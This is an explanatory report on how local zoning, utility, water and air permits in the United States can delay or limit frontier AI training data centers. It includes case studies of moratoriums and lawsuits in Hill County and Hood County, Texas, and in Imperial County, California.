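# Zoning, utility and water permits as restraints on frontier AI training sites in the United States

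## What a frontier training site needs and who can refuse it

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment to power and cool them. The most capable AI models, called frontier models, are trained in a small number of very large data centers. A company that wants to build one in the United States needs consent from the county or city for the land, from an electric utility and its state regulator for the power, and from water suppliers and environmental agencies for water and air. None of these bodies exists to regulate AI, but since 2024 many have delayed, refused or set conditions on such projects, mostly over electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. By July 2026, at least 100 localities had adopted a moratorium (a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for a type of building), according to the Brookings commentary *Data center moratoriums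 are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

How much such decisions can do to frontier training depends on what a training site needs, and on who controls each of those things.

### Power, land, water and time

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permit files, ranks SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known, at 1,246 megawatts (MW). Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, follows at 1,037 MW, and then OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing hardware, or "IT power"; cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent. They are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its figures to lie within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus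 2 second, at 946 MW, on 6 November 2026.

One gigawatt (1 GW, or 1,000 MW) can power around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Land needs vary much more than power needs. Epoch AI used satellite images to measure the older Colossus 1 in Memphis at 0.39 square kilometers, Abilene at 3.5 (875 acres) and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 11. The eight computing buildings at Abilene cover about a tenth of the site. The difference in area matters legally because a compact cluster may fit on land that a city has long zoned for industry, while 875 acres of open country will usually need rezoning.

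Construction is quick for projects of this cost. Among the sites that Epoch AI followed in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Contractors began clearing land at Colossus 2 in February 2025. According to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the site had about 239 MW of IT power that October and 946 MW by the following June, at an estimated capital cost of $35.8 billion. On that schedule, a one-year pause by a county is a serious delay even if the county later approves everything.

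A training site's water use depends on how it is cooled. AI chips are packed so densely in their racks that liquid has to carry the heat away, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes two common ways to remove that heat from the building. Evaporative cooling exposes warm water to outside air in a tower, where some of it evaporates and the operator has to replace it. The other method uses an air-cooled chiller, in which fans blow air over refrigerator coils. Operators can combine a chiller with closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid and consumes little water. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the initial fill at the company's Fairwater site in Atlanta equals the water 20 homes use in a year. The developer therefore largely decides whether a gigawatt campus is a very large water customer or a modest one.

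### Training and serving users

Training produces a model by running vast amounts of data through chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and a single chatbot reply at roughly 10<sup>14</sup>, so one run takes about as much computing as a trillion replies. Companies do these runs on frontier training clusters, which are groups of AI chips that now draw hundreds of megawatts or more.

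The two activities look the same from outside and often share a building. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2. Ostrovsky notes that companies also use many times more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on the final training run. Blocking a campus therefore affects some mixture of these uses.

Neither training a model nor running it for users has to happen near a city. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 kilometers from Texas to New York, while a model needs roughly ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Users would hardly notice the distance, and during training no user is waiting. Delays between chips do matter, because each chip works on a slice of the data and shares its results with the others before they all update the model together. One slow link leaves the other chips idle. Developers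 therefore prefer to keep a cluster on one campus, in a place with plenty of power. In the United States that has meant the Midwest and the South, where natural gas is abundant and regulation is lighter.

A training run no longer has to stay on one campus, though. Microsoft has linked its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites with dedicated fiber so that both can work on a single training job, and gives the availability of land and power as its reason for spreading the work. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* models a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. In that scenario, synchronizing the sites would lengthen training by at most 5 percent, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Nobody has tried this at that scale, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer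 large single campuses while they can get them, partly because every extra site needs its own permits. Even so, a county is in a weak position to block a training run, because it may control the best available site but rarely the only one.

### A one-gigawatt project, from land option to building permit

Suppose a developer wants 1 GW of total facility power on 900 acres of farmland outside any city. No agency licenses the whole project. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a handout for lawmakers, is subtitled "No single agency approves a data center," and the same is true elsewhere. Approvals have different names in different states, and many of the reviews overlap.

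The developer starts with an option on the land, a contract in which the owner takes an upfront fee and promises to sell at a fixed price if the developer asks within an agreed period. No public body has to approve this contract. If the owner declines, the developer looks for another parcel.

Local bodies have the most discretion over zoning. In many jurisdictions, though, data centers are allowed "by right", which means staff must approve plans that meet written standards. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that favors tighter control, objects to this in *Establish Conditional Use Permits* because it leaves the locality no chance to attach conditions. Our farmland will probably need a rezoning, which changes the uses that local law allows on a piece of land. The elected county board votes on it after a public hearing. The vote is a policy decision, so members may weigh traffic, noise,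 the county's long-term plan and the loss of farmland, and courts generally defer to them.

Other localities require a conditional use permit, also called a special use permit, which approves, case by case, a use that zoning allows only on conditions. A zoning board or planning commission applies criteria in the ordinance and has less room to refuse an applicant who meets them. But it can limit noise or require wider setbacks, and it can revoke the permit if the owner breaks the conditions, a power that AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers* stresses. A refusal of either kind ends the project on that land unless the developer wins in court or returns with a plan the board accepts, though the developer can still look for a site elsewhere.

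Local review can also take longer than construction. Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart on the website of Maryland's technology industry council, estimates 12 to 24 months for a rezoning in Maryland. The later reviews of subdivision, site and engineering plans, and the grading and building permits, bring the total to between 39 and 65 months if no stages overlap. The industry has an interest in showing the process as slow, and Colossus 2 could hardly exist if every state took that long.

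While the zoning case runs, the developer asks the electric utility for service. Engineers study whether the substations, lines and power plants can carry another gigawatt. Where a regional grid operator runs the transmission system and power market, as PJM does in Maryland, its staff take part in the study. The utility decides on technical and financial grounds. Utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their territory, so they usually set a connection date and charges rather than refuse. The charges may follow a large-load tariff, which sets published terms, including minimum payments, deposits and exit fees, for customers above a threshold that is often between 20 and 100 MW.

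The connection date can be years away. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the processing time for connection requests above 200 MW at over 55 months. Rockefeller Institute (2026) reports that the application for a 300 MW data center in the town of Tonawanda, New York, was on hold in June 2026 because of a backlog at the state's grid operator. The developer described the delay as temporary. A developer who cannot wait may use on-site power, which is generated at or beside the data center, usually by gas turbines. The Abilene site started with on-site power, with the grid connection to follow.

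The service contract or tariff then goes before the public utility commission, the state body that regulates retail electric service and its prices. Commissioners consider whether other customers would pay for the new customer's lines and plants, and whether supply would stay reliable. In Utah the commission reviews large-load contracts in a public docket, but the law requires no notice or comment period for a particular project, and some projects with private generation have little or no contact with the commission. Minnesota's commission is more involved with on-site plants. According to Minnesota Business First Stop's *Minnesota Data Center Regulatory Guide*, a non-renewable plant above 50 MW needs both a site permit and a certificate of need, for which the commission considers other ways to meet the same demand. If a commission rejects a contract, the parties can usually renegotiate it.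 Rejection of an on-site plant is a greater threat to the project, at least where the grid will have no spare capacity for years.

Developers normally get water from a city water department or a local water district, which decides whether it has the supply and the pipes. State officials get involved when a project wants its own wells or a share of a river. In Utah, the State Engineer rules on such water rights after a 20-day period for protests. Minnesota's natural resources department offers an early analysis of supply limits to any project that needs more than 100 million gallons a year. A sewer utility may accept used cooling water, sometimes only after treatment, while discharging it into a river or stream requires a permit under the federal Clean Water Act or its state counterpart. A developer refused at this stage tends to change the cooling system and keep the rest of the project,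 since closed-loop designs remove most of the demand for water.

Diesel backup generators and gas turbines need an air permit from the state environmental agency or a local air district. The regulator's staff compare expected emissions with legal limits and have little freedom to consider whether the community wants the project. The thresholds are low for a campus of this size. Utah requires an approval order for emissions of 5 tons or more a year of a common pollutant, and Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could pass the federal 100-ton threshold for major permits within a few hours of running. The public in Utah then has at least 30 days to comment, and air monitoring before construction can add about a year. An applicant struggling to get a permit can buy cleaner equipment, agree to run it for fewer hours, or move the turbines elsewhere. xAI installed the turbines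 for Colossus 2 just over the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get faster approval.

The building permit comes last. A local official checks the structure, wiring, fuel storage and fire protection against the building code and must approve plans that comply, so a developer can overcome a refusal by correcting the drawings. In Maryland this takes a month or two. In most states, a developer who holds a valid permit and has done substantial work in reliance on it acquires a vested right to finish the project under the rules in force at the time, even if the county later rewrites its zoning. Several court disputes depend on this right.

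### Where these powers come from

States create counties and cities, which the federal Constitution does not mention, and delegate to them part of the police power, the general power to protect health, safety and welfare. Local zoning depends on that delegation, and the US Supreme Court upheld zoning as an exercise of the police power in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* in 1926. State statutes determine which local bodies may zone and by what procedure, and some states give their counties very little or no zoning power.

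Courts also read the grants differently. Under Dillon's rule, a local government has only the powers that the state grants expressly or by necessary implication, so a county attorney has to find a statute that covers a new type of building. Under home rule, a state constitution or statute lets a local government govern local affairs without a separate grant for each subject. Many states mix the two. Florida's Senate Bill 484, in force since July 2026, gives local governments express authority to plan for sites of 50 MW or more, according to Compute Law Blog's *Florida zoning and land use for AI data centers*. The blog also reports that Virginia's legislative auditors recommended giving localities express authority to require water estimates and noise studies from data centers.

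A state can also take back local zoning powers. In Utah, a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority controls land use within its project areas in place of the city or county, so developers there do not go through ordinary local zoning.

The Federal Power Act of 1935 placed interstate transmission and wholesale power sales under federal regulation, now carried out by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and left retail sales, local distribution and power plants mainly to the states. The state commission therefore approves the price a utility charges our imaginary campus for power, while FERC approves the rules and charges of the regional grid operator whose lines bring the power there. The boundary between state and federal authority is hardest to draw when a customer this large connects directly to the transmission system. Most of Texas is outside this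 arrangement because its main grid, ERCOT, barely connects with those of other states. Counties have no authority over either the state or the federal part, so a county board cannot order a utility to withhold power. Zoning is likewise outside a utility commission's authority.

### Regulating the site instead of the activity

A law against frontier training would have to define it, for instance as using more than a set number of calculations to produce one model. The law could cover chips already running as well as new ones, and could still allow the same buildings to run models for users. It would also face constitutional objections over free speech and interstate commerce, and someone would have to determine what the chips inside a closed building are computing.

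Permits over land, power and water avoid that last difficulty, since an official can measure megawatts and gallons without understanding the software. Most of the proposed moratoriums also use physical measures. Of the 14 state moratorium bills that the Rockefeller Institute listed in June 2026, ten apply above a power threshold, which ranges from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Oklahoma. In the institute's summaries, only Vermont's bill singles out AI. A federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez covers sites above 20 MW that have high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, and also facilities for developing or operating AI models at scale.

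Building rules are an imprecise way to restrict frontier training. A megawatt limit on new construction would block a hall of ordinary cloud servers but not a training run on a campus that already has its permits. The question is whether refusals over land, power and water, each lawful and made for local reasons, can together limit frontier training in a way that a state could not do directly. It is also unclear whether courts would still uphold those refusals if training turned out to be the real target.

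## Hill County, Texas: a county pause without zoning power

On 12 May 2026 the commissioners court of Hill County, a rural county north of Waco, voted 3–2 to halt new data center construction for a year. A Texas commissioners court, made up of four commissioners and a presiding county judge, governs the county but generally cannot zone land outside city limits. Texas cities have zoning power, and developers increasingly avoid them. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that nearly half of the state's planned data centers are in unincorporated areas, compared with 12 percent of existing ones. The pause lasted 23 days. A developer sued, the county repealed the measure, and the two sides settled.

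### From the vote to the settlement

The moratorium covered data centers, power generation and large battery storage in the unincorporated parts of the county, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). Supporters wanted time to study the effects on water, electricity demand and emergency services. County Attorney David Holmes advised that the commissioners court had no authority to impose one. He called a Texas attorney general's opinion about solar farms "very analogous", according to The Lakelander's *Hill County passes first data center moratorium* (2026). Two of the members who voted yes seem to have agreed with him. RCM Hill's lawsuit, *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), quotes Commissioner Jim Holcomb, who proposed the measure, as saying "it's against the law", and County Judge Shane Brassell, who went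 on to cast the deciding vote for it, as saying "it's illegal".

RCM Hill, a Texas developer, had contracts to buy more than 800 acres near Hillsboro for more than $80 million. It planned to build Project Aquila there, a 1,235 MW campus that would draw about as much power as the largest AI sites now running. The company was still talking to possible tenants, so it is unknown whether the campus would have trained frontier models. On 13 May it demanded that the county repeal the moratorium within a week. The county refused, and on 27 May RCM Hill sued in the Waco Division of the federal court for the Western District of Texas. It named the county and the three members who had voted for the moratorium, and put the potential liability at more than $100 million.

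RCM Hill was in a hurry because ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was about to study large new loads together in a one-time process called Batch Zero. To stay in the batch, the company had to attest by 10 July that it held every discretionary local approval, or that it needed none. It had relied on a letter in which Brassell confirmed that Hill County had no zoning plan and required no building permit. With the moratorium in force, it could no longer make that attestation. It expected removal from the batch to delay the project by a year or more, so a pause of only a few weeks could hold the project up for much longer.

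Commissioners repealed the moratorium unanimously on 4 June. Goldenstein (2026), in The Texas Tribune, reported that the repeal came two weeks after the vote to adopt the moratorium and that the lawsuit was filed in Austin. However, the court file and the local newspaper both give 12 May as the date of that vote, and the complaint lists the Waco Division. According to The Lakelander's *County rescinds data center moratorium* (2026), Holcomb and Commissioner Larry Crumpton both said they changed sides because of the county's liability.

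At the same meeting the court approved a checklist that opponents of the projects had originally proposed. Developers of large industrial projects must submit plans and technical studies on roads, water, drainage, air emissions, noise and emergencies. They must also put money in escrow so the county can hire outside engineers to review the plans. These requirements apply when a developer wants a discretionary action from the county, such as a road agreement, a subdivision approval or a tax abatement. A developer who needs none of these has little reason to comply.

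The lawsuit continued after the repeal. On 9 June Holmes told commissioners that RCM Hill had not indicated any plan to drop it, according to The Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026). The company had withdrawn it by mid-July. The county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the developer's attorney fees, a thousandth of the sum at stake, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*, which relies on Brassell's account. The settlement did not resolve the legal questions.

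### The powers of a Texas county

RCM Hill's first claim was that the moratorium was ultra vires, meaning beyond the legal powers of the body that imposed it. Under the Texas Constitution, commissioners courts have only the powers over county business that the constitution and state statutes give them. In *State v. Hollins* (2020), the Texas Supreme Court applied this principle to the Harris County clerk and held that he had no power to send mail-ballot applications to every registered voter.

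The court used a strict form of Dillon's rule, which requires an implied power to be indispensable to an express one, not merely convenient. If a reasonable doubt remains, the court rules against the county.

Hill County would have struggled to pass this test. RCM Hill argued that no Texas statute lets a county declare a moratorium on construction. The county has express powers over roads, drainage, floodplains and the subdivision of land, but a general halt is hardly indispensable to using them, since the county can review a drainage plan without stopping every data center. It also could not rely on public health and safety, because Texas counties have no general police power. In 2023, the attorney general's office concluded that Franklin County could not impose a moratorium on solar farms. Attorney general opinions do not bind courts, but judges often give them weight.

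Legislators also had a recent chance to give counties this power. House Bill 2559, passed in 2025, sets out how cities may adopt moratoriums but does not mention counties. KERA News' *Hood County to consider another data center moratorium despite potential legal concerns* (2026) quotes State Senator Paul Bettencourt, the bill's Senate sponsor, as saying it left counties out "because they don't have the right". A sponsor's later remarks are weak evidence of what a law means, but a county that needs an express grant of power cannot rely on a statute that does not mention counties.

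Robert Paterson, who teaches land-use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, was more hopeful for the county. He told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Texas lacked "a good test case", and that Hill County was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and a stated purpose of study. Those features would help a city defend a pause as reasonable, but they do not give a county authority it lacks, so the ultra vires claim was strong. *Machines Fight Back* (2026), a National Law Review commentary for investors, also rated that claim as perhaps the developers' best legal argument in Texas.

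### Hood County and the senator's letter

Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, rejected a pause even though it had a better legal argument for one. Developers had proposed eight data centers there on more than 7,600 acres, and three of them, all from one company, could draw up to 3 GW. A 1999 state law gives the county special powers to protect the watershed of Lake Granbury and the Brazos River. Commissioner Dave Eagle argued that these powers covered a six-month moratorium on industrial development. The county attorney, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm disagreed, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Pressures DA on Appraisal District Audit*.

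Commissioners debated the proposal on 10 February 2026. Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney revealed that Bettencourt had written to Attorney General Ken Paxton that day. KSAT's *A Texas county rejects a moratorium on data center development* (2026) reports that the letter asked Paxton to investigate any county that tried to impose a moratorium and to consider legal action. Commissioners then rejected the pause 3–2, and it failed again two weeks later.

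They instead asked Paxton whether the county had the power at all. A notice from the Texas Secretary of State (2026) lists this request alongside one from Delta County, whose attorney asked about moratoriums on solar farms, batteries and data centers.

In March, Hood County tightened the reviews it already conducted under the 1999 law. The Texas Tribune reports that commissioners cut the share of a property that buildings and paving may cover from 50 percent to 10 percent and required more detail on water and energy. A citizen adviser who helped write the rules admitted he wanted them strict enough to keep out every new data center. Commissioners also revoked their approval of an 862-acre campus after a water utility refused to supply it. The developer sued, and the county faced another suit over allegedly illegal delays to two other projects.

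In July a state district judge dismissed a suit in which two developers claimed that Hood County had approved their plans automatically, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). The county had argued in a plea to the jurisdiction that the court had no power to hear the case, and a judge can accept such a plea without deciding how strict the county's rules can be. Still, Hood County could cite a statute when it reviewed individual plans, while Hill County had nothing comparable to support a general halt.

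### Whether a one-year pause is a taking

The $100 million figure depended mainly on RCM Hill's separate claim that the moratorium was a regulatory taking. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that rule to states and their counties. A regulation counts as a taking when it burdens property so heavily that the government must compensate the owner, even though the owner keeps the title. RCM Hill argued two alternative grounds, and four Supreme Court decisions largely determine how the claim would have fared.

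David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and the state then banned permanent homes on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is automatically a taking, unless property or nuisance law already barred that use.

Hill County's pause did not go that far, since the owners could still farm. The county appraised most of the land at $7,100 an acre, 93 percent below the contract price of about $100,000, but in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) the Court refused to treat a claimed loss of about 94 percent as total. RCM Hill tried to avoid this problem by measuring the loss on its contracts, arguing that the right to buy an acre worth $7,100 for $100,000 is worth less than nothing. A court would probably have rejected that argument, because it would let any buyer who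 had agreed to pay a premium for a hoped-for use claim a total loss.

Most takings claims involve less than a total loss of the property's economic value. Courts decide these claims under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal unsuccessfully challenged the city's refusal to allow an office tower above the station. Judges weigh the economic impact on the claimant, the interference with the claimant's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action.

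To show economic impact, RCM Hill could cite the threatened loss of its place in Batch Zero, although it had spent less than $1 million. Its best evidence concerned expectations, because Brassell's letter confirmed that the county required no building permit. But the letter described the current rules and did not promise to keep them. The character of the action mostly favored the county, which had adopted a temporary pause for study and had not occupied anyone's land. RCM Hill replied that the measure singled out data centers and that officials knew it was unlawful. RCM Hill had an arguable case, but owners seldom win under *Penn Central*.

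In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that even a complete ban on building is not automatically a taking if it is temporary, because the land regains its value when the ban ends. The agency had halted most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a land-use plan. Courts must therefore judge a moratorium under the *Penn Central* test, with its length as one consideration. The Court suggested that pauses of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

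Hill County's pause would have reached that mark only if it had run its full term. RCM Hill relied instead on *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that repealing a rule does not cancel the duty to pay for a taking that has already happened. That holding does not establish that 23 days of delay were a taking.

Until *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), an owner generally had to seek compensation in state court before bringing a federal takings claim. The ruling removed that requirement, so RCM Hill could go to federal court 15 days after the vote. *Knick* did not widen the definition of a taking, though, and federal courts still expect a final decision on how a rule applies to the property. Because the moratorium had a waiver procedure, the county could have argued that the claim was premature. RCM Hill argued that it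 did not have to apply for a waiver because the procedure was void and its standards too vague. Another company did request one, for a 270-acre project.

RCM Hill's case was even harder because it was a buyer. The sellers in Hill County still owned their land, and they were not plaintiffs. Contract rights can count as property, but the government does not have to pay just because a lawful act makes a contract worthless. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel cheaply, and the government requisitioned the mill's output. The company received no compensation because the government had prevented the contract from being carried out but had not taken it over.

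Even if RCM Hill had won, it would probably have received much less than $100 million, because compensation for a temporary taking usually reflects the property's rental value for that period. The repeal also came five weeks before the 10 July deadline, so RCM Hill had time to make its statement to ERCOT and avoid most of the loss it feared.

### What the threat of damages achieved

RCM Hill's strong claim, that officials had acted beyond their legal authority (ultra vires), could not produce the large sum. Under Texas law, such a suit normally leads to an order to stop, without damages for past harm. The large sum depended on the takings claim, which was much weaker, and on a due process claim over the same conduct.

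Commissioners still had good reason to give way. Hill County had about 36,000 residents at the 2020 census, so $100 million comes to roughly $2,800 each. Even a 1% chance of losing the full amount would mean an expected loss of $1 million, and the county's own attorney thought the pause was illegal. RCM Hill also sued the three officials individually on its due process claim, although it conceded that legislative immunity might protect them. In Public Citizen's *Data Center Developer Uses Courts to Bully Hill County*, Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group called the lawsuit a "bullying tactic."

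The attorney fees were a more realistic worry than the damages. Federal law lets a successful civil rights plaintiff recover them, but in *Buckhannon Board & Care Home v. West Virginia* (2001) the Supreme Court denied fees to plaintiffs whose lawsuits merely prompt the other side to change course. RCM Hill might therefore have received nothing if the case had ended with the repeal. Paying $100,000 may well have cost the county less than continuing to defend the damages claims.

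The effect of the takings claim is less clear, because the moratorium would probably have failed without it. Hood County rejected its pause before any developer had sued over a county moratorium. The senator's letter and the lawyers' advice were enough, though County Judge Ron Massingill and Commissioner Kevin Andrews also warned of lawsuits that the county could not afford. A county with clear authority to adopt a moratorium could answer the same takings claim with *Tahoe-Sierra* and would not have to defend its power to act.

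The pause had some effect while it lasted. RCM Hill claimed that talks with tenants stopped abruptly and that investors lost interest in funding its $61.75 million grid deposit. Brassell told Goldenstein that some "less desirable" projects left the county, though he did not name them. An unlawful moratorium can thus drive away a developer who depends on outside money before any judge rules on it, though RCM Hill was still proposing its campus near Hillsboro when it settled.

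## Imperial County, California: what courts ask of an emergency pause

California counties, unlike Hill County, can halt a type of development at a single meeting under a state statute, if they can show an immediate threat to the public. Imperial County, a farming county on the Mexican border, used the statute to impose a moratorium on data centers in June 2026. A judge struck it down in September because the county had not shown such a threat, and the county adopted another in October. Meanwhile, a different judge had blocked the largest project in the county on environmental grounds.

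### A project planned around the zoning code

Sebastian Rucci, a developer from Huntington Beach, wants to build a data center of about 950,000 square feet next to the city of Imperial, on land that the county governs. His company, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, describes it as "designed exclusively for advanced artificial intelligence and machine learning operations", according to a CalMatters article that WTOP republished. It would be the largest data center in California. Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026), a blog post that relays other outlets' reporting, gives its size as 330 MW, well below the gigawatt of the largest training campuses. KPBS's *Judge preparing to halt massive Imperial County data center, order environmental review* (2026) reports that Rucci has said in court filings that he could make billions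 by leasing the complex to a major technology company. The tenant would decide whether to train models there or run them for users.

Rucci designed the project to fit the county's existing industrial zoning and argued that it therefore needed only ministerial approvals, which officials must grant by right. The county issued a grading permit on that basis. In April 2026 the Board of Supervisors approved a lot merger, which combined several tracts into one site for the building. Only one of the five supervisors, Martha Cardenas-Singh, voted against it.

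Public opposition then changed the board's position. KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026) reports that the complex could use about 750,000 gallons of water a day and more power than the whole county used in 2024. On 16 June the supervisors unanimously froze data center approvals for 45 days and created a committee to study zoning rules and report in January. On 14 July they extended the freeze to mid-2027. Rucci had already sued. He told CalMatters that moratoriums exist for "very specific emergencies" and are not a planning tool.

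### What an urgency ordinance must contain

A permanent zoning change in California has to go through the planning commission and public hearings. A developer who hears of the proposed change can try to get permits before it takes effect. To prevent this, Section 65858 of the state's Government Code lets a city council or county board immediately prohibit a use that may conflict with a plan or zoning change officials are studying or intend to study within a reasonable time.

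The ordinance needs a four-fifths vote, which in Imperial County means four of the five supervisors. It expires after 45 days. After public notice and a hearing, the board can extend it by 10 months and 15 days, and later by one more year. If the board gave notice and held a hearing before the original vote, it can instead extend the ordinance once, by 22 months and 15 days. Every extension needs another four-fifths vote, and both routes end after about two years. Gilroy, a city south of San Jose, took the shorter extension in October 2026, while neighboring Morgan Hill extended its pause by about 22 months, according to the Gilroy Dispatch's *City Council extends Gilroy’s moratorium on data centers*.

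The ordinance must also contain findings, the board's written statements of the facts that justify it. The board has to find that there is a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that approving more permits would result in that threat. A county that wants time to write better rules therefore has to explain what harm more permits would cause.

This requirement also limits what a pause can cover. In *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court* (1999), a California appeals court held that merely processing an application is not a current and immediate threat. A city can refuse to approve a data center during the emergency, but its staff should keep reviewing the plans. A developer could probably defeat the part of Gilroy's moratorium that bars the city from accepting applications.

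### The ruling and the replacement moratorium

Judge Jeffrey Jones of the Imperial County Superior Court issued a tentative decision against the county in August. He wrote that the county's findings "do not identify the nature of the adverse effect", according to KPBS's *Judge poised to strike down Imperial County's data center moratorium*. The findings described concerns and a possible conflict with regulations that the county was still studying. A possible conflict satisfies the statute's planning requirement, but the county also had to show an immediate threat, and Jones concluded that it had not.

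Courts usually review local legislation less strictly than decisions on individual permits. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), an overview by lawyers, notes that judges often accept whatever evidence a legislative body presents, "no matter how weak". A moratorium that covers a whole county is legislation, so Imperial County might have expected deference. In California, however, a board can use the emergency power only if it makes the required findings, and a judge cannot make them on the board's behalf.

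Jones made the decision final in September. The court issued a peremptory writ of mandate, which orders a public body to carry out its legal duty. The county could no longer use the moratorium to refuse, delay or reject an application, according to El Imparcial's *Tribunal ordena al Condado Imperial retirar moratoria para centros de datos* (2026). Developers still had to satisfy the ordinary zoning and permit rules. By 22 September, the county was already working on a new moratorium to address Jones's concerns (Dodd, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, 2026).

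The supervisors complied on 6 October by repealing the original ordinance and its extension, and at the same meeting they unanimously adopted a replacement. In its findings, they called data centers a "current and immediate threat" to the valley's water supply and local energy production, according to KPBS's *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers* (2026). County staff's supporting evidence included other data center applications in an 11-square-mile planning area near Brawley, new federal guidelines for the Colorado River, and the environmental ruling against Rucci's project.

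The recent dates of this evidence may matter as much as its content. After an emergency ordinance ends, section 65858 allows another only if it responds to different events or circumstances. Otherwise a county could avoid the two-year limit by repeatedly adopting the same pause. Rucci could argue that the county had merely restated its old concerns, and the county could answer that the river guidelines and the environmental ruling were new.

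The pending applications are probably the county's best evidence, because they make further approvals a real prospect. The river guidelines also help, since the county depends entirely on the Colorado River for water. But the Imperial Irrigation District, a separate public utility, controls the supply, so a county permit does not by itself use any water. The environmental ruling is of limited use because, although the judge saw evidence of serious effects, his order prevents the county from approving Rucci's complex before a full review, so its approval is hardly an immediate threat.

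Losing in court interrupted the county's pause only briefly. The original moratorium had lasted about 14 weeks when Dodd reported the final ruling, and the replacement followed two weeks later. It would expire on 20 November without another four-fifths vote.

Jones's ruling does not bind other California courts, because only published appellate opinions do, but it may make officials cautious. In July, a council member in Calipatria, in the north of the county, had already cited the risk of litigation when she voted against pursuing a ban. San Diego's council nonetheless adopted a 45-day pause in October, after a developer suggested a 400 MW data center on a Navy site, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). The developer described the data center as one of several ideas, which makes it harder to show an immediate threat.

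### The environmental-review suit

The City of Imperial and the Sierra Club sued the county for approving Rucci's project without an environmental review. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires a public agency to study a project's significant effects before it makes a discretionary approval, and to adopt feasible ways of reducing them. Rucci's plan depended on the exemption for ministerial approvals, which exists because officials could not refuse or change such a project whatever a study found.

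On 9 September, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned the lot merger. The county had looked at the permits separately, although the complex also included a large battery system, natural gas generators and a power substation, all beside a residential neighborhood. Anderholt held that officials had to identify the whole project before deciding which of its permits were ministerial. KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026) reports that the county's lawyers had not opposed his tentative decision. Rucci planned to ask for a new trial and then appeal, and said his company was also looking at sites farther from homes.

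Water could make the new review difficult. Legal 500's *Fourth District Court Requires Deeper CEQA Review Of Water Supply* (2026) describes an appeals court decision on a lithium and geothermal project in the same county. The developers wanted 6,500 acre-feet of water a year from the Imperial Irrigation District for the project's 50-year life. The district's assessment supported a supply for about 30 years at most, and the court found the environmental report inadequate. Under CEQA, the report must discuss water sources that are reasonably likely to exist, but those sources need not be guaranteed.

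Rucci has sued the same district for 260 million gallons of water a year (about 800 acre-feet), or an eighth of what the lithium project needed. He proposes to stop farming 160 acres that already have water service and send their water to the data center. His source is more definite than the lithium developers' was, but the county would still have to study whether it would last.

The environmental ruling was a greater obstacle to Rucci than the moratorium. His opponents had to prove only that the project might have significant effects, not that there was an emergency, and the order has no expiry date. But CEQA still allows the county to approve the data center after an adequate review. Many states have no comparable law for private projects.

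### When a developer gains a right to finish

A properly drafted moratorium may still not apply to a developer who has a vested right, but such a right is hard to acquire in California. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a company had graded its land and spent more than $2 million on roads, drains and other work. The California Supreme Court held that the company had no vested right to build because it lacked a building permit. Under that rule, Rucci's grading permit and lot merger would not have protected him from a valid moratorium.

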